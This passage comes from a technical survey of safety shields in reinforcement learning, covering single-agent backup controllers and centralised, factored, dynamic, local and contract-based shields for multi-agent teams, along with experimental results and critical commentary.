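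For each proposed action, the shield calculates how the uncertainty grows while the controller steers back to this region. This gives one ellipsoid per step, each meant to contain the true state with high probability. The shield accepts the action if every ellipsoid avoids the unsafe states and the last one lies entirely inside the region. The check is a single calculation with no sampling, so a very strict limit takes no more computation than a loose one.

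The risks permitted at each step add up to a limit on the risk for the whole episode. If the permitted risk is 0.0001 per step, an episode of 1,000 steps stays safe with probability at least 0.9. This guarantee depends on the model's uncertainty estimates being correct and the ellipsoids being a good approximation. Violations occurred early in training, before the model was accurate enough.

At the end of training, the shielded agent was safe in all ten test tasks. Among the methods with no violations, it had the highest average return in seven tasks, including two ties, although in one of the seven its lead was much smaller than the statistical uncertainty. In a task where a cart has to move at a set speed while balancing a pole, it earned a return of 31, while a method that limits average cost earned 152 and was safe with probability 0.98.

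The most complex task used a one-legged hopping robot with 11 state variables, and the shield intervened at every step. The robot earned the full reward for not falling, but the backup controller, not the learned policy, chose every action. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that such systems may need better or learned backup controllers.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) learns the backup policy by training it to minimise the probability of ever violating the specification. It combines the environment with an automaton, as the 2017 shield does, so the specification can refer to past events. The method has three versions. In the first, the transition probabilities are known and the guarantee holds from the start of training. In the second, the agent estimates them from data and the guarantee is statistical. In the third, the agent learns the risk of each action directly, without a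 model, and the theory shows only that the estimates converge to the right values. The rigorous results are for environments with finitely many states, and an extension to neural networks needs a well-calibrated model.

A backup policy that always does the same thing can also lose reward when several safe actions exist. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025), the shield simulates the safe alternatives and chooses among them by expected performance. In grid worlds, even a short lookahead could be enough to find the best path.

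### Shields that merge and split

A single shield for the whole team requires heavy computation as the team grows, while separate shields for fixed regions can leave agents waiting at a border because neither shield has information about the other side. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) lets the shields change with the agents' positions. Each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states it can reach within $k$ steps. When agents come close to each other, their shields merge into one that checks their joint action, and when they move apart, it splits again. If the whole team gathers in one place, the shields merge into a single large one, which again requires heavy computation.

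Unlike MAMPS, this method has no backup policy. Each shield solves a safety game that lasts $k$ steps, and the system computes a new one after those steps or when an agent is about to leave the covered area. Xiao and colleagues offer a proof that the agents are safe at every step, but it assumes that the agents can win each new game from their current state. If $k$ is too small, they may not be able to, like the vehicle at speed 4. Requiring the agents to be able to stop safely at the end of each game would close this gap.

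In grid worlds with four agents, dynamic shields and shields with fixed regions both prevented all collisions, but agents with dynamic shields needed fewer steps to reach their targets. Xiao and colleagues then tested larger teams with continuous movement, momentum and a brake. They compared the shield with a collision penalty and with control barrier functions, which restrict an agent's commands near the edge of the safe states. All the methods used the same learning algorithm. The table shows averages for a task in which the agents spread out to different targets.

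| Agents | Collisions with penalty | Reward with penalty | Reward with barrier functions | Reward with dynamic shields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.3 | −84 | −75 | −77 |
| 8 | 10.0 | −119 | −118 | −112 |
| 12 | 38.2 | −141 | −138 | −129 |

Neither the barrier functions nor the dynamic shields allowed any collisions. The shields had an advantage in reward only in the larger teams. In these tests, the shield used the true dynamics.

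In the last experiment, the shield used a small neural network trained on 300,000 roll-outs to predict the agents' movements. The share of steps without a collision stayed above 90% with four and eight agents, and fell by no more than 5% from the smaller team to the larger. A rate of 90% would mean a collision in one step out of ten, compared with none when the dynamics were known. The safety proof doesn't account for errors in the learned model, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that these could undermine the guarantee. They also removed the brake for this experiment, so the collisions could be due to the model, the missing brake or both.

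## One shield for a whole team, and shields divided by region

A centralised shield treats the whole team as one agent whose action is the joint action of all its members. Factored shielding divides the map into regions, each with a shield that checks only the agents currently in it. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues proposed both in 2021, and Adalat and colleagues list their paper as the first work on multi-agent shielding. The regions are fixed in advance, whereas some other methods use shields that merge and split during a run.

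### A centralised shield for two robots

In the corridor example, designers compute the shield by solving a safety game, as for a single agent, except that the team picks one of nine joint actions in each round. The game's states record the signed distance $d$ between blue and orange. Blue starts in cell 3 and orange in cell 4, so $d$ is −1 at the start.

The safety formula has to include actions as well as distances because the robots can collide while trying to swap places. In a swap, $d$ jumps from −1 to 1 without ever being 0, so an automaton that checked only for $d = 0$ would not detect the collision.

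Whenever the robots are in different cells, (stay, stay) keeps them apart, so every state with $d \neq 0$ is in the winning region. Unlike the cart's game, this game has no unrecoverable states.

When the robots propose (stay, left), the shield looks up the result for $d = -1$ and finds that the distance would become 0, which is outside the winning region. It therefore substitutes (stay, stay). Both robots receive the environment's reward for staying, but only orange also receives the penalty, because the shield changed its action.

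The shield only reads and replaces actions, so it works with any learning algorithm. However, the argument that a single agent still converges with a shield doesn't extend to a team, because multi-agent algorithms generally have no convergence guarantee even without one. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues therefore checked convergence only by experiment.

### Changing as few actions as possible

For a team, minimal interference also requires each correction to change the actions of as few agents as possible. To correct (stay, left), orange can stay or move right instead, or blue can move left. Each of these changes only one robot's action, so the rule permits all three, and the shield in the example makes orange stay. For (right, left), making one robot stay isn't enough, because the other would still run into it. A correction that changes only one action must make that robot back away, which gives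 (left, left) or (right, right). The pair (stay, stay) is also safe but changes two actions.

With more robots, the rule can produce odd results. Suppose blue is in cell 2, orange in cell 3 and a green robot in cell 4, and they propose (right, right, stay). Orange would run into green. If only orange's action changes, it either stays and blue runs into it, or it moves left and tries to swap places with blue. If only blue's action changes, orange still runs into green. The only single change that works is moving green to the right, so the shield would penalise green, the only robot that proposed to stay still. Stopping blue and orange might seem fairer, but it takes two changes, and the rule counts every change equally.

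### Why the method stops scaling

If each robot has five actions (stay, up, down, left and right) and the map has 50 free cells, each additional robot multiplies the number of joint actions by 5 and the number of joint states by 50.

| Robots | Joint actions | Joint states | Combinations of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 25 | 2,500 | 62,500 |
| 3 | 125 | 125,000 | 15.6 million |
| 4 | 625 | 6.25 million | 3.9 billion |
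| 10 | 9,765,625 | about $10^{17}$ | about $10^{24}$ |

Abstraction helps less as the team grows. In the six-cell corridor, $n$ robots can stand in $6^n$ arrangements. If only the distances between them matter, arrangements that differ by a shift along the corridor count as one, which leaves $6^n - 5^n$. This cuts 36 arrangements to 11 for two robots, but only 60.5 million to 50.7 million for ten, a reduction of 16%.

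In 2021, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues reported results for a centralised shield with two robots on all four of their grid maps, but they couldn't compute one for more than two. Xiao and colleagues later wrote that the method fails with two robots, which doesn't match those results.

A centralised shield can take too long to compute even for two agents if each has a more complicated state. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) tried to compute one for a line of three cars, where agents control the two rear cars. The state consists of the three cars' speeds and the two distances between them, and the shield must keep each distance above 0 and below 200 metres. They stopped the computation after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. With the upper limit reduced to 50 metres, it took 78 minutes, whereas computing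 separate shields for the cars took 3 seconds.

### Two shields for one corridor

Factored shielding replaces the large game with several small ones. In the corridor, one shield can cover cells 1 to 3 and another cells 4 to 6. The first shield distinguishes four positions for each robot: cell 1, cell 2, cell 3 and "outside". Each shield has a fixed number of places that any robot can fill, and its game allows for any combination of actions by the robots in those places. Designers can therefore compute all the shields before the robots start.

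Besides the ordinary actions, the games contain two requests, "join" and "leave". If the robots again propose (stay, left), the shields handle it in three phases:

1. **Assignment.** Blue stays in cell 3, so only the first shield has to check it. Orange wants to cross from cell 4 to cell 3, so the algorithm turns its "left" into a request to leave the second shield and a request to join the first.
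2. **Checking.** The first shield receives (stay, join), which would put both robots in cell 3, and replaces it with (stay, stay). The second shield is responsible only for orange and allows it to leave.
3. **Coordination.** Orange may cross only if both shields agree. Because the first refused, the algorithm makes orange stay in cell 4 and gives it a penalty.

The outcome is the same as with the centralised shield, although neither of the two shields had the exact positions of both robots.

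### Why a refusal is safe

A refusal could cause a collision in the region the robot wanted to leave. Suppose a green robot in cell 5 wants to move into cell 4 just as the orange robot tries to leave it. If the second shield let green move on the assumption that orange would leave, the first shield might then refuse orange's move, and green would run into orange.

This cannot happen because, in the second shield's game, any request to leave may fail. The shield therefore keeps green out of cell 4 until orange has left. Its decisions are safe whether or not the other shield accepts orange, which is the main step in the proof that factored shields prevent every violation.

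The same assumption prevents robots from swapping places across a border. If blue tries to move from cell 3 to cell 4 while orange tries to move the other way, each shield has to assume that the robot in its border cell may stay there. Both shields therefore block the incoming robot, and neither robot moves. This changes two actions where a centralised shield would change only one, so dividing the shield also makes interference less minimal.

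Factored shields also slow the robots down. If cell 3 is empty, a centralised shield lets the orange and green robots move left together, but factored shields make green wait one step while orange crosses the border. In a long line of robots, each one has to leave a gap at the border.

A robot that is refused permission to cross a border must also have a safe action available. In these grid worlds, it can always stay in its cell. A vehicle that needs several steps to stop would have to request permission well before the border, and the games would have to include its speed.

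### Collision penalties without a shield

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues first tested what penalties alone can achieve. Two robots had to reach different targets on each of four grid maps (ISR, Pentagon, MIT and SUNY). A robot received 100 for reaching its target, −1 for each move, −10 for hitting a wall and, in the standard setting, −30 for hitting the other robot.

The researchers then varied the collision penalty. With independent Q-learning, in which each robot ignores the other, raising the penalty did not reliably eliminate collisions, and the robots took many more steps to reach their targets. On the MIT and SUNY maps, some robots learnt to give up on their targets to avoid risking a collision. With CQ-learning, in which a robot takes the other into account only where it has detected a conflict, a fairly low penalty quickly reduced the number of collisions, but not to zero.

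### Two robots on four maps

The next experiment added shields to CQ-learning. Each factored shield covered a block of 3×3 cells. Every shield, centralised or factored, took less than two minutes to compute on an ordinary computer. The robots trained for 1,000 episodes and then completed ten test episodes, in which they still chose a random action 5% of the time. The table shows averages over ten training runs.

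| Map | Fewest possible steps | Steps: no shield | Steps: centralised | Steps: factored | Reward: no shield | Reward: centralised | Reward: factored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISR | 5 | 8.66 | 7.03 | 7.31 | 89.53 | 93.85 | 93.74 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 10.96 | 12.08 | 13.20 | 88.96 | 88.44 | 84.88 |
| MIT | 18 | 42.93 | 28.38 | 29.96 | 30.38 | 73.94 | 37.96 |
| SUNY | 10 | 13.97 | 11.97 | 14.02 | 84.78 | 88.44 | 83.77 |

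The shielded robots never collided. Without a shield, the robots averaged between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions, depending on the map. These seem to be totals for all ten test episodes, since independent Q-learning had 72.6 collisions on the SUNY map in episodes that lasted only 35 steps on average.

The robots earned more reward with the centralised shield than without a shield on three of the four maps. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that removing unsafe actions can make learning more stable. The factored shields did worse than the centralised one on every map, though only slightly on the ISR map.

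The largest gap in reward was on the MIT map, where the robots scored 73.94 with the centralised shield and 37.96 with factored shields. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues attribute such losses to delays when robots switch shields. But the robots took only 1.6 more steps with factored shields, and at −1 per move that accounts for less than 2 of the 36 points. The rest must have other causes, such as hitting walls or failing to reach a target, but the paper doesn't break the rewards down.

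Robots without a shield got the best result on this map. Using independent Q-learning, they needed 20.84 steps, earned a reward of 77.33 and had no collisions in the tests. A designer couldn't have relied on this algorithm, because it averaged between 11.6 and 72.6 collisions on the other maps. Still, the result on this map shows that the reward gained by adding a shield depends on the learner used for comparison.

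### Four agents crossing paths

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested larger teams on two navigation tasks with four agents, too many for a centralised shield. The agents learnt with MADDPG, an algorithm in which each agent trains neural networks to imitate the policies of the others. The original environment is continuous, but the researchers restricted positions to multiples of 0.1 and gave each shield a block of 5×5 positions. The guarantee therefore applies to the simplified environment and not automatically to the continuous one.

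| Task | Collisions without a shield | Collisions with factored shields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross | 207.2 | 0 |
| Antipodal | 14,419.2 | 0 |

The figures are totals for 20,000 training episodes, averaged over ten runs. Without a shield, the agents had about one collision per 100 episodes in the cross task and about 70 per 100 in the antipodal task.

Agents with and without shields earned similar rewards in the cross task, but the unshielded agents earned more in the antipodal task. They had little reason to avoid collisions, because the penalty was only 1 point per collision and averaged about 0.7 points per episode. If a collision meant a broken robot, a realistic penalty would probably reverse the result. Still, the shielded agents' lower reward shows that they made slower progress towards their targets.

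These experiments support the claim that factored shields can handle more agents than a centralised shield, but only up to four agents. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues expect that enough shields together could monitor a large team, but they didn't test this.

### What the division by hand assumes

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues chose the regions by hand, using what they knew about each problem. This division works only if each violation can be detected within a single region. Collisions meet this condition because both robots are in the same cell or, in a swap, because the border rule covers them.

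Shields for separate, non-overlapping regions could not enforce a rule that robots must keep an empty cell between them. With the blue robot in cell 3 and the orange robot in cell 4, the robots break the rule, but each shield registers the other robot only as "outside". Overlapping regions could solve this problem. They wouldn't help with a rule that at most two robots in the whole building may transmit at once, because the robots could be anywhere. The designer would need a central count or a fixed quota for each region.

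The method also depends on robots being spread out, for example across many warehouse aisles rather than in a queue at one loading dock. In a block of 3×3 cells, each robot has ten possible positions, including "outside", so a shield for two robots must consider 100 arrangements and a shield for ten must consider ten billion, however large the map is. Brorholt and colleagues therefore argue that factored shields don't scale significantly better unless very few agents ever interact.

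When placing borders, the designer also has to anticipate traffic before the robots have learnt their routes, because a border across a busy doorway makes robots wait where they are already crowded. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues left the automatic choice of regions to future work. Factored shields need a finite map because the designer computes them all in advance, so Xiao and colleagues couldn't use them in their unbounded environment.

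Both methods also assume reliable communication. A centralised shield has to receive every robot's state and proposed action, and return corrections, before any robot moves. Factored shields need the same exchange within each region, and neighbouring shields must agree whenever a robot crosses a border. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022) criticised existing multi-agent shields for making strong assumptions about communication and full observability. When these assumptions hold, central control can still be a useful benchmark. In 2026, Adalat and colleagues used a shielded team with a single central policy as an upper-end reference for the rewards of agents that act separately.

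## Shields that each agent applies alone

A local shield restricts one agent's actions, using only what that agent can observe. No central program has to correct the team's actions at run time, and in most designs the agents exchange no messages while they act. But each agent chooses without knowing what the others are choosing at the same time, so every combination of actions that the shields permit has to be safe.

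In the two-agent example from Adalat and colleagues, each agent picks 0 or 1, and only (1, 1) is unsafe. If each local shield must ensure safety whatever the other agent does, both shields block 1. This leaves only (0, 0) and rules out the team's best safe pair, (1, 0).

The agents can do better if they agree beforehand. If agent 2 may pick only 0, agent 1 can safely pick either number, which makes (1, 0) possible again. In general, local shields permit a product $R^1 \times R^2$, meaning every combination of an action from agent 1's list $R^1$ with one from agent 2's list $R^2$. The three safe pairs don't form a product, because any product that contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) also contains (1, 1). The two largest safe products are $\{0,1\} \times \{0\}$ and $\{0\} \times \{0,1\}$. The agents must agree in advance on one of these products, because if each uses its longer list, (1, 1) becomes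 possible.

### Splitting a central shield

*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) presents an algorithm that computes a central shield and then splits it into local ones. As Adalat and colleagues describe it, the algorithm starts in each situation from one joint action known to be safe, then tries to add more to each agent's list of allowed actions. It keeps an addition only if every joint action the lists then allow is safe and each agent can still work out by itself which state the shield will be in next.

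Suppose the two robots in the corridor stand next to each other, away from the walls, with blue on the left. The central shield permits six joint actions. Starting from (stay, stay), the algorithm can add only "left" for blue and "right" for orange, which gives the robots four of the six. They lose (left, left) and (right, right), because each is safe only if both robots move. These shields still permit more than local shields that assume nothing about the other robot's actions, which would force the robots to back away from each other.

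The result depends on the starting action and the order of the additions. In the two-agent example, starting from (0, 0) and extending agent 1's list first gives the product that contains the best pair, while extending agent 2's list first gives the product without it. The construction as described does not use the reward, so whether the team keeps its best action depends partly on chance.

Melcer and colleagues report that agents with these local shields performed about as well as agents with a central shield in several tasks. The method removes the need for communication at run time, but it still requires computing the central shield beforehand, which ElSayed-Aly and colleagues managed for only two robots in their grid worlds.

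### Agents that see different things

The first version also required all agents to observe the same information. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) drops this requirement. This makes the problem harder because an agent's list has to be the same in all states that it cannot tell apart.

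Call the situation in the two-agent example $x$. Suppose agent 2 cannot tell $x$ from another state $y$, where agent 2 must pick 1 to stay safe. Its shield must then prescribe 1 in both states, so agent 1 may pick only 0 in $x$. If agent 1 also cannot tell $x$ from a state $z$ where agent 1 must pick 1, no pair of local shields is safe, although a central shield could choose safe actions in all three states.

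A choice in one state can affect lists in many others, so it isn't enough to treat each state separately. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) describes the 2024 method as based on SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions. A variable could represent "agent 2 may pick 1 when it sees this observation". The conditions would be that no unsafe joint action has all its parts permitted, and that every agent always has at least one permitted action. A SAT solver either finds lists that meet these conditions or proves that there are none.

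Melcer (2024) reports in a poster on local shields that shielded agents had no collisions during training or evaluation in grid worlds, including a task in which the agents have momentum. Without shields, the agents collided thousands of times during training.

These methods need a model and a safety specification. *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, presents a learned shield for which the designer supplies neither. Its structure ensures several properties that a shield should have. In experiments, the shield significantly reduced safety violations while largely preserving the agents' ability to earn reward. This is a much weaker result than ruling out violations, and the method assumes that every agent sees the full state.

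### Promises in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues compute each local shield without a central shield, using a small model that contains only what the shield's agent observes. In the line of cars described earlier, each model contains the car's own speed, the speed of the car in front and the distance between them.

Brorholt and colleagues count an observation as safe only if every full state that fits it is safe. Otherwise, a shield built from the small model could permit unsafe states. In the two-agent example, suppose each agent sees only its own number. The number 1 occurs in a safe pair, (1, 0), but if both agents' shields counted 1 as safe for that reason, they would together permit the unsafe pair (1, 1).

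This strict rule often means that no local shield exists. A car can keep its distance from the car in front, but it can't stop the car behind from hitting it. In the model, a collision halts both cars and leaves them uncontrollable, so a car hit from behind can no longer control the gap in front of it. No shield can then guarantee that gap, even if the car can see the distance behind it.

The solution is to let the cars rely on each other's guarantees, which is called assume-guarantee reasoning. Brorholt and colleagues number the cars from back to front. Car 1, at the back, guarantees that it will keep a safe distance from car 2 and assumes nothing about the other cars. Car 2 gives the same guarantee for car 3, but can assume that car 1 will never hit it. Each car's guarantee depends only on the guarantees of the cars behind it.

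The proof follows the same order. Car 1's shield enforces its guarantee whatever the other cars do. Adding the shield to the system only removes possible behaviours. Every behaviour that remains therefore satisfies car 2's assumption, so car 2's shield works as intended. The same argument then applies to each car in turn, up to the front. The agents settle these assumptions and guarantees when they compute the shields, so they don't need to exchange messages while driving.

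### From hours to seconds

The earlier three-car comparison, in which a central shield took 78 minutes to compute and local ones took 3 seconds, used a maximum distance of 50 metres. With the full range of 200 metres, Brorholt and colleagues needed 6.5 seconds to compute a local shield. They used this shield for nine controlled cars behind one that moves at random. The controlled cars can share it because they all face the same task, so a longer line would need no further computation.

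The second test was a chemical plant with ten production units, each with its own storage tank. Each agent can open or close three inflows to its unit but cannot stop the outflows. It sees only the volume in its own tank and a shared clock. No tank may overflow, and the tanks of the two units that supply the consumers must never run empty.

Unit 9, one of these two, has two outflows that together can take up to 6.3 litres per second. Its external supplier may provide as little as 2.15 litres per second, so on that supply alone a full 50-litre tank could empty in about 12 seconds. With all three inflows open, the unit receives at least 6.45 litres per second, which is just enough, but only if the units that feed it don't run dry. Brorholt and colleagues therefore require a guarantee for every unit that its volume stays between 0 and 50 litres. The guarantees for units 1 to 3 depend on no other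 unit, those for units 4 and 5 depend on units 1 to 3, and the dependence continues down the plant. Two kinds of shield were enough for all ten units, and computing them took less than a second. A central shield was infeasible because the agents have more than a billion joint actions.

These gains depend on finding suitable promises, which the researchers did by hand. They call this "an art", although the promises in both tests follow quite naturally from the safety specification.

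### Training one agent after another

The shields also simplify learning, because once collisions are impossible, nothing that happens behind a car affects what it observes. The controlled car nearest the front can therefore learn first, followed by each car behind it in turn. Each agent trains with finished policies in front of it, so its environment doesn't change while it learns. Brorholt and colleagues call this cascading learning. In both the car and plant examples, it proceeds in the opposite direction to the promises.

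The car test sums the distances between the cars over 100 seconds, and a lower total is better. Cars that acted randomly within their shields had a total of 71,871, and a single shielded policy for the whole line did only slightly better. Cascading learning reduced the total to 26,435, which is an average gap of about 29 metres if the distances are added once a second for the nine cars.

Brorholt and colleagues also trained cars without shields, using MAPPO, a widely used algorithm for teams. They penalised unsafe states, doubling the penalty until safety stopped improving. The best policy reached a cost of 16,854, or an average gap of about 19 metres, but at the risk of a crash. Other training runs gave very different results, and the penalties often raised their costs above 100,000. In the plant, cascading learning had the lowest cost, at 172, compared with 292 for the single shielded policy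 and 291 for the best unshielded agents.

Each agent minimises only its own cost, so cascading learning may not find the best result for the team. For example, a car has no reason to drive more evenly, even if that would help the cars behind it. Brorholt and colleagues prove the weaker property that if each agent finds a unique optimum for itself, the result is Pareto optimal.

### Relying on one another

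A fixed order isn't always available. On a ring road where every car is controlled, no car is at the back to give the first guarantee, so each car would have to rely on the one behind it.

When each agent's guarantee depends on its neighbours' guarantees, the reasoning can be circular and prove nothing. *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of nine connected crossings, each of which keeps its queues short provided its neighbours do. If all nine are congested, every one of these conditional guarantees still holds, because none of the conditions is met. Induction over time solves this problem. All the crossings must start within their limits. Then, at every step, each must be able to stay within its limits for one more step, given that its neighbours are within theirs now, so no crossing relies on an unproven assumption about the future.

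Kazemi and colleagues extend this idea to probabilities. Each component learns its policy in a game against its neighbours, which may behave in the worst way that still meets their own specifications. The method requires neighbours to share some information. At the crossings, an agent learns whether a neighbouring queue has fewer than 10 cars, 10 to 20, or more than 20. In the game, the opponent picks one of these ranges, the agent chooses its action, and the opponent then picks the exact state within the range.

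Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of success that two components can secure in their games. The main theorem states that the probability of both specifications holding is at least

$$p_1 \cdot p_2$$

Kazemi and colleagues consider the extension to more components straightforward. With nine crossings and a probability of 0.99 each, the bound would be $0.99^9$, or about 0.91. They accept a lower bound because finding the best policies with limited or no communication is undecidable over an unlimited time span, meaning no algorithm can solve every case.

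The researchers tested the method on a laptop. Two agents learnt in 10 minutes to swap places on a 4×3 grid without meeting. Sixteen rooms arranged in a circle had to stay between 17 and 23 degrees for 40 steps and reach 21 to 22 degrees at some point. The rooms are all alike, so they needed only one policy, which also took 10 minutes to train. The policy for the nine crossings, where every queue had to stay at or below 20 cars throughout 100 steps, took 100 minutes. They estimated success rates for the rooms and crossings from 1,000 simulations each. The theorem applies to exact solutions of the games, which neural networks only approximate. The method produces policies rather than shields, so nothing blocks an unsafe action at run time.

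### Certifying a whole contract

Adalat and colleagues use induction to build shields with an absolute guarantee. Their contracts consist of one obligation per agent, each written as an LTL safety formula. In the two-agent example, agent 2's obligation could be "always pick 0", with no extra obligation for agent 1. A program certifies a contract if the obligations together imply the team's safety specification and the agents can keep all of them from the start without communicating.

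For the second check, the program turns each obligation into a safety automaton and combines these automata with a model of the environment, so a state $x$ records both the situation and the status of every obligation. Then it solves a safety game like the cart's, with one change. The cart's computation looked for a single safe action, while this one looks for a product of action lists, $R = R^1 \times \dots \times R^n$, in which no list is empty. It starts with the set $W_0$ of all states and repeats

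$$W_{k+1} = \{\, x \in W_k : x \text{ breaks no obligation, and for some } R,\ \mathrm{Post}(x,a) \subseteq W_k \text{ for all } a \in R \,\}$$

where $\mathrm{Post}(x,a)$ contains every state that could follow joint action $a$. When the set stops shrinking, it is the winning region. In each of its states, the program selects a suitable product and gives agent $i$ the list $R^i$.

The soundness proof uses the same induction as the proof for a single-agent shield. If each agent chooses only from its list, the joint action belongs to the selected product, so the team never leaves the winning region and all the obligations hold. Together, the obligations imply the safety specification. The agents can rely on one another because the program has checked all the obligations together at every step.

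A single safe joint action is also a product of lists, each containing one action. So whenever a central shield could keep the obligations, its winning region contains the same states as the one above. In the extreme case, every list has only one action and the agents follow a script in step. A contract changes only which actions the agents can take within that region.

This flexibility requires a computation over the full state of the team, as a central shield does, and over the automata as well. Contract shielding therefore gives up the small models that cut Brorholt and colleagues' computation time from hours to seconds. Adalat and colleagues also require that each agent be able to determine its own list from what it has observed and the contract in force. Otherwise, the agents would have to communicate.

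### Why a stricter contract can earn more

When several products are suitable in the same state, the program selects the one whose lists contain the most actions in total, though that product isn't always the most useful.

In Level-Based Foraging, one of the test environments, two agents have to collect an item that neither can lift alone. The specification forbids failed attempts, so once both agents stand next to the item, lifting is safe only if they do it in the same step. A shield that assumes nothing about the other agent can never allow lifting, because the other agent might do something else. Adding "lift" to longer lists of allowed actions doesn't help, since one agent could then lift while the other moves away. The only safe product of lists that includes the joint lift gives both agents "lift" as their sole action. The program favors longer lists, which would rule this product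 out, so the contract must also require the agents to cooperate.

A contract with as few restrictions as possible can therefore prevent the team from doing its job, even though it looks like the safest choice. Adalat and colleagues certify a library of contracts before training and use the team's reward to choose among them. They prove that if some contract in the library permits the best safe policy, the best result achievable with the library equals that policy's result. They don't prove that the library contains such a contract or that the agents will find the policy.

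### Choosing a contract by trial

The choice among contracts is a bandit problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. The agents train under one contract for a block of 5 or 10 episodes and record the average reward. After trying every contract once, the selector picks the one with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_C + \beta \sqrt{\frac{\log(1 + N)}{N_C}}$$

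where $\hat\mu_C$ is the average reward under contract $C$, $N_C$ is the number of blocks with that contract, and $N$ is the total number of blocks, or 1 if the total is smaller. The second term favours contracts that the team has rarely used, and $\beta$ sets how strongly.

The agents improve during training, so old results become misleading. After each block, the selector multiplies all earlier counts and rewards by 0.95. A result from 14 blocks ago has about half its original weight, and the total $N$ never exceeds 20.

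This works for a handful of contracts, but it would be a problem for hundreds. If the team last used a contract 100 blocks ago, its count has fallen below 0.01, and with $\beta = 1$ the second term is over 20. This could easily outweigh the differences in reward, and the selector would keep returning to the contract the team had used least recently. Adalat and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0 for Level-Based Foraging to avoid repeatedly trying contracts with low rewards. They call the contract library for this environment small, although the program certified 390 contracts for it, so the selector may have used a shorter list.

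Switching contracts is safe because it happens only between episodes, and each new episode starts in the new contract's winning region. The agents have to communicate between episodes to agree on the contract and share their rewards. After training, they can keep one contract and no longer need to communicate.

### Six benchmarks with two or three agents

The table shows the default version of each benchmark. A candidate is a possible contract that the program examined.

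| Benchmark | Agents | Safety specification | Candidates | Certified | Possible without trust? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car Platoon | 2 | Keep a safe gap | 12,001 | 22 | Yes |
| Flatland (trains) | 2 | No deadlock on a single track | 4,097 | 337 | Yes |
| Level-Based Foraging | 2 | No failed attempts to lift | 4,097 | 390 | Yes |
| Connector (routing) | 2 | Keep reserved routes clear | 4,097 | 81 | No |
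| RWARE (warehouse) | 2 | Give way to robots carrying requested shelves | 1,369 | 16 | No |
| Pressure Plate | 3 | The runner can always get back | 2 | 1 | No |

The last column shows whether local shields can enforce the specification without assuming anything about how other agents will act. Adalat and colleagues call these factorised shields, which differ from the factored shields for separate regions. In Connector, an agent cannot force its teammate off a reserved route. In the warehouse, an unloaded robot may block one that carries a shelf. The two then have to move in compatible ways in the same step, so no action by the blocking robot is safe against everything the other might do.

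In Pressure Plate, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, crosses to a goal. A holder that walked away could trap the runner, so unless the runner can trust the holders to stay, its shield must keep it in front of the first door. In the certified contract, the holders promise to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, which lets the runner pass through. This contract doesn't seem to need mutual reliance, since a holder can stay on its plate whatever the runner does, so Brorholt's ordered method might have handled it too.

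Only six of the 847 certified contracts across the six benchmarks impose obligations stricter than the specification, and none of those six are in the warehouse benchmark. Checking the agents' lists together, without extra promises, was therefore enough to obtain a shield there.

In settings where shields without trust exist, contract shields earned more reward than those shields, and came close to the reward of a shielded team with a central policy. These results come from three runs of a million steps per setting. Adalat and colleagues compared 15 algorithms, but the only local shields among them were contract shields and shields without trust, so the experiments don't show whether contracts do better than a split central shield or ordered promises.

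They also provide little evidence about larger teams. The default car benchmark has two controlled cars, speeds from 0 to 2 and gaps of up to 20, whereas the 2024 study had nine controlled cars, speeds from −10 to 20 and gaps of up to 200. Selecting contracts hardly affected training time, which was about an hour or less, not counting the time needed to build the library.

### Local shields that keep track of time

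An agent with a limited view can learn something from past events, and Yang and Yoshida generate local shields that use this information. They model the problem as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of a team whose members act on separate, incomplete observations and share a reward.

In the extreme case, two agents see nothing, so their observations never change and a shield without memory would have to permit the same actions at every step. Yang and Yoshida let the designer specify a sequence of safe states that takes both agents to their targets. Each local shield counts the steps and permits only moves that follow this sequence. The model checker PRISM confirmed that neither agent can collide or run out of permitted actions, whatever policy it follows.

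For less predictable tasks, the designer can add branches and loops, such as "if the team is in one of these states, continue this way". A program turns this description into a global shield, then into local ones. Each local shield keeps a set of situations that fit what its agent has seen, and permits an action only if it is on the agent's list in every one of them. If no action qualifies, Yang and Yoshida count this as a shield failure.

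Of the two descriptions tested, the simple one only requires the next state to be safe, and it mostly makes agents stay where they are. The other has a separate branch for every combination of observations, so it forbids far fewer moves. The table shows results for this branching shield on a 4×4 grid with nine obstacles, where agents choose randomly among the permitted actions.

| Agents | View | Collision | Shield failure | All reach their targets |
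| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | no shield | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% |
| 2 | 2 cells | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | 1 cell | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| 2 | none | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | no shield | 96.9% | 0% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 2 cells | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 1 cell | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |

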